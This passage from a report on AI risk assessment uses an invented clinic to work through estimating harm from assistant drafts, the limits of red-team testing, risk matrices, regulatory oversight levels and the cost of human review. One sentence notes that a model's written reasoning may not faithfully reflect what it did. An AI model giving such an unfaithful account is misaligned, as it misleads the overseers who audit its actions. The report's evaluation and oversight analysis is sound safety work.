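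Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated experts on questions with known answers. They took published results showing how often various AI systems succeed at hacking tasks, hid one result and asked for the missing number. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 were off by an average of 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, depending on the model and the set of tasks. By comparison, two panels of human experts in an earlier study of malware differed from each other by 16.6 points. Without the names of the systems and tasks, however, the simulated experts' estimates were useless, and on two of the three sets they were slightly or moderately negatively correlated with the true values. The models apparently relied on what they knew about particular systems, and they would have no such knowledge of the clinic's assistant. The simulated experts' ranges also contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases.

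Small errors in the factors of a risk estimate can compound. If a calculation multiplies four factors and each is 10% too low, the result is 34% too low. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of human estimates on average and never differed by more than 15%, but the researchers warn that the total risk may still come out too low.

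Models may also rate risks lower than people do. Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, asked 50 technology and security professionals and five models from 2025 to rate the risk in an imaginary supplier's answers to 18 security questions. The professionals' ratings averaged 3.60 out of 10 and the models' averaged 1.94, although the two groups ranked the answers similarly (a correlation of 0.81). Pinto and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate risk, but the study doesn't establish this, because an imaginary supplier has no true risk to compare the ratings with and the professionals disagreed widely among themselves.

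For a clinic, the closest evidence comes from *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), which compared clinicians' ratings of chatbot conversations with those of an LLM judge, GPT-4o. The conversations were with simulated users at risk of suicide. Agreement was 0.81 on a scale where 1 is perfect. In 61 of 1,350 pairs of ratings (4.5%), the clinician rated the potential for harm as high and the judge did not. In another 53 pairs, only the judge did. The 4.5% is a share of all pairs, including those about harmless conversations. If clinicians had rated the potential for harm as high in 300 pairs, for example, the judge would have missed about one in five of those.

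The clinic could reasonably use a model to check its ranking of failures and to generate arguments for the discussion, but it needs people and tests to estimate the numbers.

### Pilot tests and the rule of three

In a pilot test, the clinic takes past messages, removes the patients' names, has the assistant draft replies and asks nurses to label each draft as harmful or not. Suppose they find 6 harmful drafts among 300 of type C. The estimated likelihood of harm is 2%, but with so few harmful drafts the 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 0.7% to 4.3%.

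A test that finds no harmful draft doesn't show that p is zero. If each draft is harmful with probability p, independently of the others, then the probability that all n drafts are harmless is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 300 clean drafts, the upper bound on p is 3/300, or 1%. With 50 type C drafts a day, a rate of 1% would mean one harmful draft every two days.

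*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the number of clean tests needed to rule out different rates. The last column adds the time the invented clinic would take to receive that many type C messages.

| Rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Days of type C messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 6 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 60 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 599 |

Kaur argues that a test that finds no failures is good evidence about common failures but very poor evidence about rare ones. A test of 520 prompts would find no failures only 0.5% of the time if the true failure rate were 1%, but about 95% of the time if the rate were 0.01%.

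The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, but often they aren't. If the clinic writes ten versions of the question about a missed dose, the assistant may get most of them right or most of them wrong. A standard correction divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of similar prompts in a group and ρ is the correlation between their results. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9, so 300 drafts count as about 158 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 1.9%. Kaur treats the correction as an approximation, but similar prompts always make a clean result less informative.

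A team also has to be clear about whether it is counting prompts or responses, because a model can answer the same prompt well once and badly the next time. Kaur cites a test of Anthropic's Claude 2 with 328 prompts and five responses to each. Anthropic reported that four prompts had produced a response more harmful than a refusal, but not how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. The published figure therefore doesn't show how often users would receive a harmful response.

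Nurses who label the drafts can miss errors too. If they label all 300 drafts as harmless but recognise only two thirds of harmful ones, the true rate of harmful drafts could still be about 1.5%.

### Why testing can't settle everything

Test messages may differ from the ones patients will send. A developer who invents messages will probably write short, clear ones about a single problem. Even real messages from last summer contain little about winter flu or a drug that doctors began to prescribe in autumn. Kaur compared two well-known sets of test prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Those sets imitate attempts to misuse a model, so they may resemble real attacks more closely than they resemble ordinary use.

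If the clinic tests only messages in English, even 10,000 drafts without an error don't establish a limit on the error rate in Spanish, unless there is some reason to think the two rates are similar. The clinic should draw its test messages at random from recent ones, then add messages from groups that a random sample would mostly miss and report the results for those groups separately.

Rare, severe harms are even harder to estimate. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) mentions unsafe outputs with a probability of one in a million, which a team that samples ten responses per prompt would almost certainly never see. The clinic would struggle to detect even much more common harms. Suppose that one type C draft in 10,000 contains advice that could kill a patient. The assistant would write 12,500 type C drafts in a year of 250 working days, so the clinic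 should expect slightly more than one dangerous draft a year. To rule out that rate, nurses would have to read almost 30,000 drafts, more than two years of messages, and find no such advice in any of them.

Searching for failures can be more efficient than waiting for them to turn up. In an illustration by Kaur, a search has a 90% chance of finding the harm if a model is unsafe and a 10% chance if the risk is acceptable. One such search that finds nothing gives about as much evidence of safety as 4,400 clean prompts in a test for a harm rate of one in 1,000. But finding nothing is useless as evidence if the search would probably have missed the fault anyway, so the team has to know that its search works. It could try the method on a version of the assistant that has a known fault.

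The clinic therefore has to guard against the worst failures partly through the system's design. It can keep the assistant from handling some messages or use software to block some replies, and the reasons for doing so hold whether the failure rate is one in 10,000 or one in 100,000.

### Average and worst-case impact

H is an average, so it can hide the rare, severe harms that people worry about most. In the clinic's invented estimate, 90 of every 100 harmful type C replies that reach patients lead to a few days of symptoms and some extra calls, at $1,000 each. Nine lead to a hospital stay, at $40,000 each. One leads to death or permanent injury, which the clinic prices at $1,550,000. The total is $2 million, so H is $20,000, although none of the 100 cases costs that amount.

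The worst case makes up more than three quarters of the total. If it happened once in 1,000 harmful replies instead of once in 100, H would fall to about $6,000, and the clinic could not learn which frequency is right from a pilot test of a few hundred drafts. *SHARP* (2026), a method for measuring social harm from language models, is based on the view that worst-case failures drive such harm more than average behaviour does, and uses statistics that are sensitive to them. More simply, the clinic can record the worst plausible outcome beside H. It might then refuse a risk that looks acceptable on average, because it could not afford the worst outcome or because no saving would justify that outcome.

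### Objections to pricing harm in money

If the clinic measures harm in dollars, it can compare an overdose with a missed appointment, and either one with an hour of a nurse's time. Many people object to this because no amount of money can make up for some losses, such as a death. The method of pricing can also be unfair. If the clinic valued an injury by the patient's lost earnings, harm to retired people would count for very little. If it counted only its own costs, such as compensation, it would count nothing for a patient who never connected her illness with the reply. Even a fair total doesn't show that the clinic saves the time while the patient suffers the injury.

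A clinic that leaves some replies unread because its nurses are busy accepts some harm in exchange for their time, even if it refuses to put a figure on that trade-off. A written figure at least gives people something to dispute. It helps to separate facts from values, as Hemming, Burgman and colleagues do by asking experts only about facts. Nurses and doctors can estimate how many patients would end up in hospital, but their expertise doesn't settle how bad that is compared with a hundred missed appointments, and patients should have a say in that judgment.

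If the harms are all of one kind, the clinic could measure them in a natural unit such as hours of rework or days of illness. If they are mixed, it could use a scale. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) rates likelihood and severity separately from 1 to 7, with likelihood judged for the particular user. For example, advising someone with no income to take on major debt rates a 7 for likelihood, because that person will almost definitely be harmed. Scales are quick to use and account for vulnerable people. But a 6 isn't necessarily twice as bad as a 3, so multiplying the ratings can mislead, as it did with the clinic's risk priority numbers.

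Some organisations assess risk without calculating it. IMDA describes how Dayos, a software company, assessed an agent that handles IT support requests. For each type of request, Dayos asked how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. This method works well when the answers differ widely, as they do for resetting a password and changing a security setting. It is less useful for deciding whether a nurse should review 250 routine test results a day.

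Another approach is to calculate how serious an error would have to be to change the decision, without assigning a fixed value to errors. Lijo (2026) borrows this method from health economics in *Counting the Bandages*. In one example, a tool saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per 100 tasks, so it is worth using only if an error takes less than 18/0.03, or 600 minutes, to deal with. People who can't agree on the exact time may still agree that it is far above or far below ten hours. If their estimates fall on both sides of that figure, they have to settle the disagreement.

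### The clinic's estimates

The clinic decides to use dollars, and to record the worst plausible outcomes separately. These are its invented estimates for drafts that go out without review:

| Type | Likelihood (p) | Impact (H) | Expected loss per draft | Drafts per day | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: administrative | 1% | $5 | $0.05 | 700 | $8,750 |
| B: routine test results | 0.5% | $400 | $2 | 250 | $125,000 |
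| C: medication or new symptoms | 2% | $20,000 | $400 | 50 | $5,000,000 |

Type A drafts go wrong twice as often as type B drafts, but their expected loss per draft is only a fortieth as large. A clinic that looked only at error rates would have its nurses review type A drafts when they should be reviewing type B.

To decide whether a nurse should read a particular draft, the clinic compares the cost of her time with the expected loss from that draft. The yearly total, which assumes 250 working days, shows how much the clinic could gain from preventing a whole class of errors, for instance with better software. A type of reply with an expected loss of $50 per draft that came up once a month would cost $600 a year, far less than the yearly total for type B, at $2 per draft. Losses in a single year can also differ greatly from the average, because one mistake can cause many errors. If someone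 enters the wrong normal range for a blood test, the assistant could misreport hundreds of results before anyone notices, and losses that year could be far above the average.

The estimates are rough, but the order of the three types doesn't depend on exact figures. If the likelihood for type C were 0.5%, the bottom of the experts' range, the expected loss would still be $100 per draft, or 50 times the figure for type B. If H were also $6,000 instead of $20,000, the expected loss for type C would be $30 per draft.

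## From risk estimates to levels of human oversight

The clinic has estimated the expected loss from each type of reply, but it still has to decide what a nurse should do about a draft with an expected loss of $2 or $400. Governments and companies have published schemes that turn judgements of risk into levels of oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS (2026), states the principle behind most of them in a checklist for automated decisions: processing that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights needs more formal, robust and fail-safe oversight, while a lighter approach may be enough for lower risks. The schemes measure risk differently, and some leave much more to the organisation's judgement than others.

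### Singapore's matrix

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) proposed one of the simplest schemes in the second edition of its *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), a voluntary guide to AI in general. Besides human-in-the-loop and human-over-the-loop, it includes human-out-of-the-loop, in which the system carries out its decisions and nobody can override them. To choose a level, an organisation rates the probability and severity of harm each as low or high, then locates that combination on a two-by-two matrix.

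PDPC doesn't set thresholds between low and high, because a hospital that worries about wrong diagnoses and a clothing shop that worries about poor recommendations would set them differently. It applies the matrix to one case, an online shop that wants to recommend food automatically, where the harm is a recommendation that doesn't suit the customer. PDPC rates the severity as low, because customers still decide whether to buy, and concludes that no human needs to be involved. The conclusion would be the same whether the probability of harm was high or low.

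That conclusion depends on how the shop defined the harm. A customer with a nut allergy who trusted a recommendation could end up in hospital, and a shop that had listed this harm would not have rated the severity low. PDPC calls the example a simple illustration and suggests trying the method on harder cases.

The framework includes the real case of Grab, a ride-hailing company whose software matches drivers with more than 5,000 trips a minute. If a person spent ten seconds checking each match, Grab would need over 800 people working at any moment. The company also judged that a poor match usually does little or no harm to life. It chose a human-out-of-the-loop approach and keeps reviewing how the model performs.

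PDPC says that, besides probability and severity, an organisation may consider whether the harm is physical, whether it is reversible, whether the people affected can obtain redress, and whether a person could realistically take part in the decision. In high-speed financial trading, for instance, nobody could approve each trade in time.

Grab's two reasons supported the same conclusion, but they can conflict. If a mistake could injure someone and nobody could check the decisions in time, the organisation would have to prevent the mistake by other means or leave the decision to people, because the lack of time would not make the injury acceptable. For safety-critical systems, PDPC advises that a person should be able to take control and have enough information to act sensibly, or that the system should shut down safely where human control isn't possible.

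One product can also need two levels of oversight. Suade Labs, which sells software for regulatory reporting, keeps a person in the loop to interpret the results, because this takes expert knowledge and a mistake could put a customer in breach of the rules. It uses human-over-the-loop for tuning the model, since some customers prefer false alarms to missed cases and others prefer the reverse. The clinic could likewise have a nurse approve medication replies while a manager monitors the rules that sort the messages.

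### Approval at particular steps

A single level of oversight poorly suits an agent that takes dozens of actions in one task, most of them harmless. In its 2026 framework for agents, IMDA recommends requiring approval at significant checkpoints and lists four kinds of checkpoint. The clinic's examples are invented.

| Checkpoint | IMDA's examples | A possible equivalent in the clinic |
|---|---|---|
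| High-stakes actions | Editing sensitive data; final decisions in healthcare or law | Advice about a dose |
| Irreversible actions | Permanently deleting data; sending communications; making payments | Sending a reply |
| Atypical behaviour | Using a database outside the agent's work; choosing a delivery route twice the median length | A reply about parking that draws on the patient's psychiatric notes |
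| Actions chosen by the user | Purchases above an amount the user sets | Any reply to a patient whose doctor has asked to see it first |

If the clinic applied the row on irreversible actions literally, a nurse would have to approve all 1,000 replies a day, because nobody can unsend a message. It makes more sense to require approval only for replies whose consequences nobody could undo in time, which would exempt most administrative replies.

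CodeBuddy, Tencent's agent for writing software, combines several of these checkpoints. By default, it can read files freely but needs approval to edit them, and the approval lasts only for that session. An organisation can relax the settings for a prototype and tighten them for a project that uses sensitive data. If a command looks suspicious, CodeBuddy can ask for approval again even if the user has approved similar commands.

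IMDA also recommends short approval requests that make the risk clear, instead of long logs. A yes or no may be enough for access to a database, but a reviewer may need to edit a complicated plan. An organisation can also require written reasons for a high-risk approval. If the reviewer is unreachable, the system should refuse the action by default. The clinic would therefore hold medication replies when no nurse is on duty. It would then have to give patients another way to reach someone, because a delayed answer about an urgent symptom can also do harm.

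### How one company sorted its support requests

The software company Dayos sorted its internal IT requests into three tiers by its answers to its three questions about severity, reversibility and feasibility of review.

| Share of requests | Examples | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests, questions about status | The agent proposes a solution and the employee who asked confirms it; no engineer takes part |
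| 30% | Updates to the list of accounts, failed connections between systems | The agent diagnoses the problem and proposes a repair; an engineer must approve it |
| 10% | Releases of new software, security changes, changes to permissions | People do the work; the agent takes no action |

The percentages are shares of requests, not of types of request, so a few common types could account for most of the 60%. Dayos also has a reviewer audit a sample of the automated cases "biweekly", which could mean every two weeks or twice a week. The reviewer sees how the agent classified each request and how confident it was. Elsewhere in its framework, IMDA cautions that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did, so an auditor should also compare the action with the original request.

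Dayos treats everything in the automated tier as fully reversible. This is convincing for a password reset, but less so for access requests. An administrator can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but can't undo what the employee read or copied in the meantime. A request for access may also look much like a change to permissions, which Dayos doesn't let the agent handle, so a classification error could move a request from the strictest tier to the loosest.

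This account comes from Dayos itself, which reports that the agent replaced its old ticketing system in 45 days and cut licence costs by $121,000 a year. It doesn't report error rates, how many mistakes the audits found, or how often engineers rejected a proposed repair. The case is a useful model for sorting work, especially because the agent is not allowed to do some of it, but it provides no evidence that the work was sorted correctly.

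### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal government leaves less to each organisation's judgement. Its departments must assess any automated system that makes or supports an administrative decision (one that can affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests). They use the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire that gives points for answers indicating risk.

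| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| Total | 65 | 169 |

Another 41 questions cover consultation and safeguards and are worth up to 77 points. A department that earns at least 80% of these points, or 62, may deduct 15% from its risk score. The final score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines the level: up to 25% is Level I (little or no impact), up to 50% is Level II (moderate), up to 75% is Level III (high), and anything above that is Level IV (very high). The department completes the questionnaire when design begins and again before launch, then publishes the result.

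The level determines how much a person has to do. In the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a system at Level I or II could decide without direct human involvement. At Levels III and IV, people had to intervene at specific points and make the final decision.

The government amended the directive on June 24, 2025, according to its report *Progress on AI in government*. Its 2024 consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, kept the same division but described the human's work in more detail. At Levels I and II, people would take part in quality assurance and be able to override the system. At Levels III and IV, they would also review the system's decisions or recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness, and a human would still make the final decision. According to the tool's instructions,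 dated May 2026, the amended directive requires more human involvement at higher levels. The government may have changed the draft before adopting it, so departments would need to check the amended text for the exact duties.

The deduction can determine whether a human has to make the final decision. Suppose a system has 90 risk points, or 53% of the maximum, which puts it at Level III. If it earns enough points for safeguards, its score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and it drops to Level II. The same deduction would move any system that starts between 51% and about 59% down to Level II. Good safeguards may justify less review, but some of the safeguard points are for consulting people and protecting privacy, which wouldn't stop a system from wrongly refusing someone a benefit.

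Adding up points also lets low scores in one area offset high scores in another. A system with the maximum for both decision and impact, and no points elsewhere, would score 60 out of 169, or 36%, which is Level II. A real system would probably get some points for its data and algorithm, but serious consequences alone can't bring it to Level III. Under the instructions, a department should choose the lowest-scoring answer when it doesn't know the true one, so a department that knows little about its system may get a lower score than one that has investigated.

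The questionnaire has advantages over a matrix that each organisation fills in for itself. Different departments answer the same questions, and the public can read the results. The assessment also covers systems that only help a person decide, so a department isn't exempt because an official makes the final decision. For example, the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* treats a generated summary as within scope if an official reads it when deciding who is eligible for a programme.

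The clinic could use this method even though it isn't a federal department. It would need to score each type of reply separately. If it scored the whole assistant at Level III because of the medication replies, a nurse would also have to decide on answers about parking.

### Autonomy instead of likelihood

Likelihood is hard to estimate for language models, as the clinic found. In *Generative AI in Systems Engineering*, Otten, Reis and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem with a matrix that combines impact with autonomy, meaning how independently the model works. The matrix is for engineers who use language models to design cars and other complex products.

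The framework has four levels of autonomy. An assisted model improves what the user has written, and a guided model makes suggestions that the user must approve. A supervised model does a defined task while someone monitors it, and a fully automated model acts without oversight. Impact is low, medium or high. Each combination of autonomy and impact falls into one of four risk levels, from minimal to high, and higher levels require more demanding safeguards.

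Otten and colleagues, for example, give a low risk rating to a tool that checks engineering requirements and suggests better wording. The tool is guided, because an engineer approves every change, and its impact is medium, because a bad requirement can affect later work. Another tool, which tells people without legal training whether a law applies to their situation, is high risk because it is fully automated and has a high impact. The researchers suggest that a legal expert may need to check its answers.

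The autonomy rating in this matrix already includes the level of oversight, so the clinic can't use the matrix to look up how much oversight is right. It can instead rate the same task with and without a nurse's approval and compare the safeguards each version needs. MSD, a pharmaceutical company described in IMDA's framework, uses autonomy in a similar way. It sorts its agents into five levels, approves the lowest quickly, and wants software that enforces its policies during operation before it allows the highest.

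Leaving out likelihood makes the rating quicker but loses information. A tool that gives bad advice once in ten answers gets the same rating as one that does so once in 10,000. Otten and colleagues treat exposure (how widely people use a tool) separately, so it doesn't change the rating. Their safeguards also don't always become stricter in the way one would expect. They call a human in the loop crucial at medium risk, but at high risk they ask only that human oversight remain possible at all times, along with more testing and fallback mechanisms. They acknowledge that the framework still needs validation, and neither example measures whether it reduces errors.

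### Where the law requires a person

The law may require an organisation to involve a person even if the organisation estimates that review isn't worthwhile. The two most relevant laws are European, and they require different things.

The EU's AI Act sets duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) lists hiring, education and migration among the uses the Act covers. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *Humans in automated decision-making under the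 GDPR and AI Act* contrasts this requirement with older law.

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve every output, so human-on-the-loop oversight can be enough. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where in most cases two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties would apply to the listed uses from August 2, 2026, and to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 at the latest, so an organisation should check which dates are in force for its kind of system before it plans around them.

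Having a person make the final decision doesn't necessarily take a system out of the high-risk class. In the hiring system that Punzi and colleagues analyse, a language model scores and shortlists applicants and staff make the final decision, but the high-risk duties still apply. The researchers also warn that a company building on another company's model may not get the technical information it needs, which can make it hard for the eventual user to oversee the system properly.

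Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated processing if the decision has a legal effect on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation can still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can demand that a human intervene and can contest the decision. The rules are stricter for health data.

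The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, gives examples under the similar British law. An automatic refusal of an online credit application has a significant effect, while a recommendation of what to watch next usually doesn't. Most of the clinic's replies about parking and opening hours wouldn't have a significant effect either. A reply telling a patient that she doesn't qualify for a treatment might, even though the clinic could easily have classed it as administrative.

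An organisation can't avoid Article 22 by having somebody click "approve" without thinking. *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), from the Dutch data protection authority, quotes European guidelines that rule out "fabricating human involvement" and require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. Sterz and colleagues set similar requirements for an effective reviewer. If the clinic were in the EU, it could add a rule that any draft refusing care goes to someone who can grant it, whatever the expected loss.

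### Cox's critique of risk matrices

Outside these legal requirements, many organisations rely on a risk matrix. The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox argued in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that this method can rank risks in the wrong order, and the clinic's figures show how. Suppose the clinic draws a two-by-two matrix that divides likelihood at 1% and impact at $1,000.

| | Likelihood below 1% | Likelihood of 1% or more |
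|---|---|---|
| Impact of $1,000 or more | | Type C: 2%, $20,000 |
| Impact below $1,000 | Type B: 0.5%, $400 | Type A: 1%, $5 |

The matrix rates both administrative replies (type A) and test results (type B) as low severity. It ranks type A higher because type A errors are more likely, even though a type A draft has only a fortieth of the expected loss of a type B draft. The ranking is wrong because the matrix records that type A errors exceed the likelihood threshold, but not that a type B error causes 80 times as much loss.

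The clinic could move the line for impact to $100, which would put type B in the top row. Type B would then have high impact and low likelihood, while type A would have low impact and high likelihood. The matrix doesn't show which combination is worse, so the clinic would have to decide. Other lines would cause problems for other pairs of types.

The top-right and bottom-left cells are safer to compare. With the original lines, every risk in the top right has an expected loss of at least 1% of $1,000, or $10, and every risk in the bottom left has an expected loss below $10, so the matrix correctly ranks type C above type B. Cox proposed, as a minimum standard for a matrix, that every risk with the highest rating should be larger than every risk with the lowest. This standard does not guarantee that comparisons involving the ratings in between are correct.

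The problem is worst when common errors are mild and rare errors are severe, which is typical. In a simple case along the lines of Cox's argument, likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1, each scale is split into low and high at 0.5, and the two values always add up to 0.75. A risk with likelihood 0.35 and severity 0.4 is rated low because both values are below 0.5, and its product is 0.14. A risk with likelihood 0.05 and severity 0.7 is rated medium because its severity is above 0.5, but its product is only 0.035. Every medium risk has a product below 0.125 and every low risk has a product of at least 0.125, so following the ratings would be worse than choosing at random.

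Risks with the same rating can also have very different expected losses. Type C, with an expected loss of $400, is in the top right corner, but a type with an expected loss of $10 could be there too. Cox estimated that typical matrices can be used to correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of risks.

He also objected that people can't rate severity objectively when the consequences are uncertain. For example, most harmful type C replies lead to a few days of symptoms, but a rare one kills or permanently injures the patient. A nurse who thinks of the usual case and a doctor who thinks of the worst case could rate the severity differently even if they agree on all the facts.

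### What matrices are good for, and how to repair them

Matrices remain popular partly because they are quick. A group can sort 30 failures on a whiteboard in an afternoon, while estimating them all with the IDEA protocol would take several days. Everyone can see where the group placed each failure and argue about it, including a receptionist or patient who couldn't follow a discussion of confidence intervals. For Grab's trip matching or a shop's recommendations, the right level of oversight may be clear enough that better estimates wouldn't change it.

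Multiplying two poor guesses doesn't produce a good one, so a numerical risk estimate can look more precise than it is. This is a weak reason to prefer ratings such as "low" and "high", though, because choosing one also requires a guess. A written guess of 0.5% is easier to test than "low", and the clinic can correct it if it turns out to be wrong.

A sensible compromise is to use the matrix for discussion and support its ratings with numerical estimates. At the least, the clinic should define each line in writing and record its estimates of likelihood and impact beside each rating. It can then calculate the expected loss whenever two types of output are close or a line separates them.

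When the estimates are rough, a scale where each step is ten times the last works better than "low" and "high". For likelihood, the clinic could count harmful drafts per 10,000 and give 0 points for 1 to 9, 1 point for 10 to 99, and 2 points for 100 to 999. For impact, it could give 0 points for $1 to $9, 1 point for $10 to $99, and so on. It would then add the points instead of multiplying them, because each point represents a factor of ten.

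| Type | Harmful drafts per 10,000 | Points | Impact | Points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 2 | $5 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 50 | 1 | $400 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 200 | 2 | $20,000 | 4 | 6 |

This puts the three types in the right order, but the scale is coarse. Rounding down can reduce both the likelihood and the impact by a factor of almost ten, so two types with the same total could differ in expected loss by a factor of nearly 100. The order could also be wrong for types whose totals are one point apart, but not for those two or more points apart, provided the estimates are in the right bands. The clinic can therefore be confident about where type C ranks, but it needs the actual figures to compare types A and B.

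No scale can handle harm that is too serious to trade against saved time, so an organisation can add overriding rules that apply whatever the score. Dayos's decision to keep security changes away from its agent works this way, and IMDA's checkpoint for irreversible actions can too. Such rules need careful wording. If the clinic required approval for every reply that could conceivably contribute to lasting harm, the rule would cover all the test results and some of the instructions for blood tests, and the nurses would be reading most of the day's messages.

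The clinic settles on a narrower rule that requires a nurse to approve a reply if an error in it could lead to death or lasting injury and software can't reliably rule that error out. All type C replies meet this condition. For type B, software can compare each reply with the laboratory's flag and look for repeat tests that the doctor ordered, so a nurse only has to review replies that fail these checks or that the software can't interpret. The assistant is still not allowed to handle messages about chest pain.

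Type A replies go out without individual approval, while a manager monitors the number of failed checks and can switch the assistant off. The exception is a reply that refuses care, which needs approval from someone who can grant that care. The remaining replies, type B replies that pass the software's checks, are too risky to ignore but not dangerous enough for the overriding rule. Whether a nurse should read them depends on what her time costs and how many of the errors she would catch.

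## Calculating when human review is worth its cost

The clinic still has to decide whether a nurse should read the type B replies that pass the software's checks. For each draft, it has three choices: release it unread, have a nurse review it, or withhold it and have a clinician write the reply from scratch. It can estimate the average cost of each choice and pick the cheapest.

### What each choice costs

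Besides the likelihood p and the impact H, the clinic needs four numbers. Like its other figures, these are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Clinic's value |
|---|---|---|
| r | Cost of one review | $4 |
| d | Catch rate: the share of harmful drafts that the nurse stops or corrects | 60% |
| f | Share of good drafts that the nurse wrongly stops | 0 |
| b | Cost of withholding a good draft | $40 |

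The cost of a review is the easiest input to estimate. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a paper on content moderation, multiplies the total review time by the reviewers' hourly rate. Each review costs $4 if a nurse earning $60 an hour takes four minutes, and $40 if a clinician earning $120 an hour takes 20 minutes. The catch rate is harder because nobody has reviewed real drafts yet, so the 60% is an assumption. Setting f to zero overstates the value of the nurses' review, since any reviewer will sometimes stop a good draft.

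The average cost per draft is then:

| Choice | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Release | pH |
| Review | r + p(1 − d)H + (1 − p)fb |
| Withhold | (1 − p)b |

Releasing a draft costs H if it is harmful and nothing if it isn't. Reviewing a draft always costs r. If the draft is harmful, the nurse misses it with probability 1 − d, which adds a cost of H. If the draft is good, the nurse wrongly holds it back with probability f, which adds a cost of b. Withholding a draft prevents any harm from it but wastes the draft if it is good.

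For simplicity, the last formula assigns no cost to withholding a harmful draft, because somebody would have had to write that reply anyway. It also treats the clinician's own replies as harmless, an assumption that matters for type C.

### The break-even probability

Review costs less than release when

r + p(1 − d)H + (1 − p)fb < pH

Moving every term that contains p to the right gives r + fb < p(dH + fb), so review is cheaper when p is above the break-even probability:

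p* = (r + fb) / (dH + fb)

If nurses never stop a good draft, p* simplifies to r/(dH), the cost of a review divided by the average loss it prevents when the draft is harmful. For type B, that is 4/(0.6 × 400), or 1.67%. If nurses stopped 5% of good drafts, p* would rise to 6/242, or about 2.5%.

The same reasoning is much older than language models. A program that sorts inputs into classes can have a "reject option", which lets it decline to answer when it is likely to be wrong. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces research on this to 1970, when C. K. Chow published a rule for when to decline. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for declining, the program should decline whenever its best answer has a probability of error above c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example with two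 classes and a c of 0.2, in which the program answers only if one class has a probability above 80%.

The clinic's formula reduces to Chow's rule, with a threshold of r/H, if the reviewer catches every harmful draft and never stops a good one. For type B, that threshold is 1%. The real threshold is higher because the nurse misses 40% of harmful drafts, so each $4 review prevents less harm on average.

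The quality expert W. Edwards Deming applied the same ratio to factories, dividing the cost of inspecting a part by the cost of accepting a defective one (Baudin, 2017). By his rule, a factory should inspect every part if the share of defective parts is above that ratio, and otherwise none. The same rule applies to the clinic if all it knows about type B drafts is that 0.5% of them are harmful. Reviewing half of them can't be the cheapest policy, because review has the same expected cost and benefit for every draft. The clinic might still read a sample to check the 0.5% figure, or use a classifier's scores to pick out the riskier drafts.

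All of this assumes that a review removes a fixed share of the harmful drafts. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) instead assumes that a fixed share of outputs is wrong after review, regardless of how many were wrong before. Review is then worthwhile only if the likelihood of error exceeds that share plus r/H. For example, if 1% of replies were wrong after a nurse reviewed them, her review would make drafts with a 0.5% error rate worse, so it would not be worthwhile even if her time were free. This assumption is better for reviewers who introduce mistakes, for instance by changing a dose that was already right.

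On either assumption, no single threshold works for every output type. *Removable Defects* (2026) describes the escalation threshold as an economic quantity that must change with the stakes. The clinic's p* is 1.67% for type B but 0.033% for type C, where the impact is 50 times as large.

There is also an upper threshold, above which a draft is too risky to be worth reviewing. Doctors face a similar choice when they decide whether to test a patient. According to *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), a doctor should withhold treatment if a disease is unlikely enough, treat at once if it is likely enough, and test only in between. For drafts, with f at zero, withholding becomes cheaper than review when p is above

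(b − r) / ((1 − d)H + b)

### The clinic's results

| Type | Release | Review | Withhold | Review beats release when p is above | Withholding beats review when p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
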